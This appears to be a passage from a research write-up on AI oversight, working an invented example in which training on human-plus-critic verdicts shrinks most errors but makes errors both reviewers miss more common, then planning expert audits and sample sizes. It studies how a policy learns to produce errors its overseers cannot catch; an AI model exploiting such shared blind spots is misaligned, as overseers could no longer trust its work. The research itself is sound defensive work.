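The table shows the reweighting formula's predictions for an invented case. As in earlier examples, 40% of the initial outputs are wrong, people miss 40% of the errors, the critic misses 30%, and their misses are independent. Every task starts with the same mix of correct and wrong outputs. The team rejects any error that either member finds. Approved outputs score 0.9, rejected ones score 0.2, and the penalty weight is 0.35.

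| Who misses the error | Initial share of outputs | After training on people alone | After training on people with the critic | After training on experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.8% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Only the person | 11.2% | 14.1% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Only the critic | 7.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Both | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| All errors | 40.0% | 24.3% | 13.7% | 8.3% |

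The critic helps people catch many errors they would have rewarded on their own, and total errors fall from 24.3% to 13.7%. But errors that both people and the critic miss become slightly more common than without the critic, and their share of all remaining errors rises from a quarter to half. Reporting only accuracy would show a clear benefit from assistance but hide this change.

If the team's misses were pure luck, all four classes would shrink by about the same factor. If extremal Goodhart were the main problem, many late errors would be of kinds absent from the initial sample. In the invented case, errors that both reviewers miss cannot exceed 7.4% of outputs if they score the same as correct ones. A higher share would mean they score better than correct outputs or that training has produced errors the formula doesn't cover.

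After training, the experts would audit random outputs without knowing which policy had written them. The audit should cover both rejected and approved outputs, because the prediction concerns how often the policy makes each kind of error. The experts would also need to sort any new errors with the help of people and critics who hadn't taken part in the training.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 4.8% to 6.9%, the researchers would need to audit about 2,000 outputs before training and another 2,000 afterward. Comparing the policies trained on assisted and expert verdicts would take only about 170 outputs from each, because the predicted difference is much larger (6.9% versus 1.0%). These figures don't account for random variation between training runs, so the researchers would need several runs of each kind.

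Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a model's traits more common. If the method can treat each class of error as a trait, it might help explain the results by showing whether hidden errors spread because the team rewards them directly or because they accompany something else the team rewards.

Researchers could try the design at lower cost on mathematics problems, with a weak AI judge in place of the person. Kenton and colleagues already had the policy, the judge, the critic and the true answers, so researchers would mainly need to add a step that sorts the errors before training. But the critic in that setup learns along with the policy, which changes its blind spot, so they would have to re-sort the errors at each stage. An AI judge may also defer to a critic more or less than a person would, so only a trial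 with people could measure how much human deference adds to the joint blind spot.
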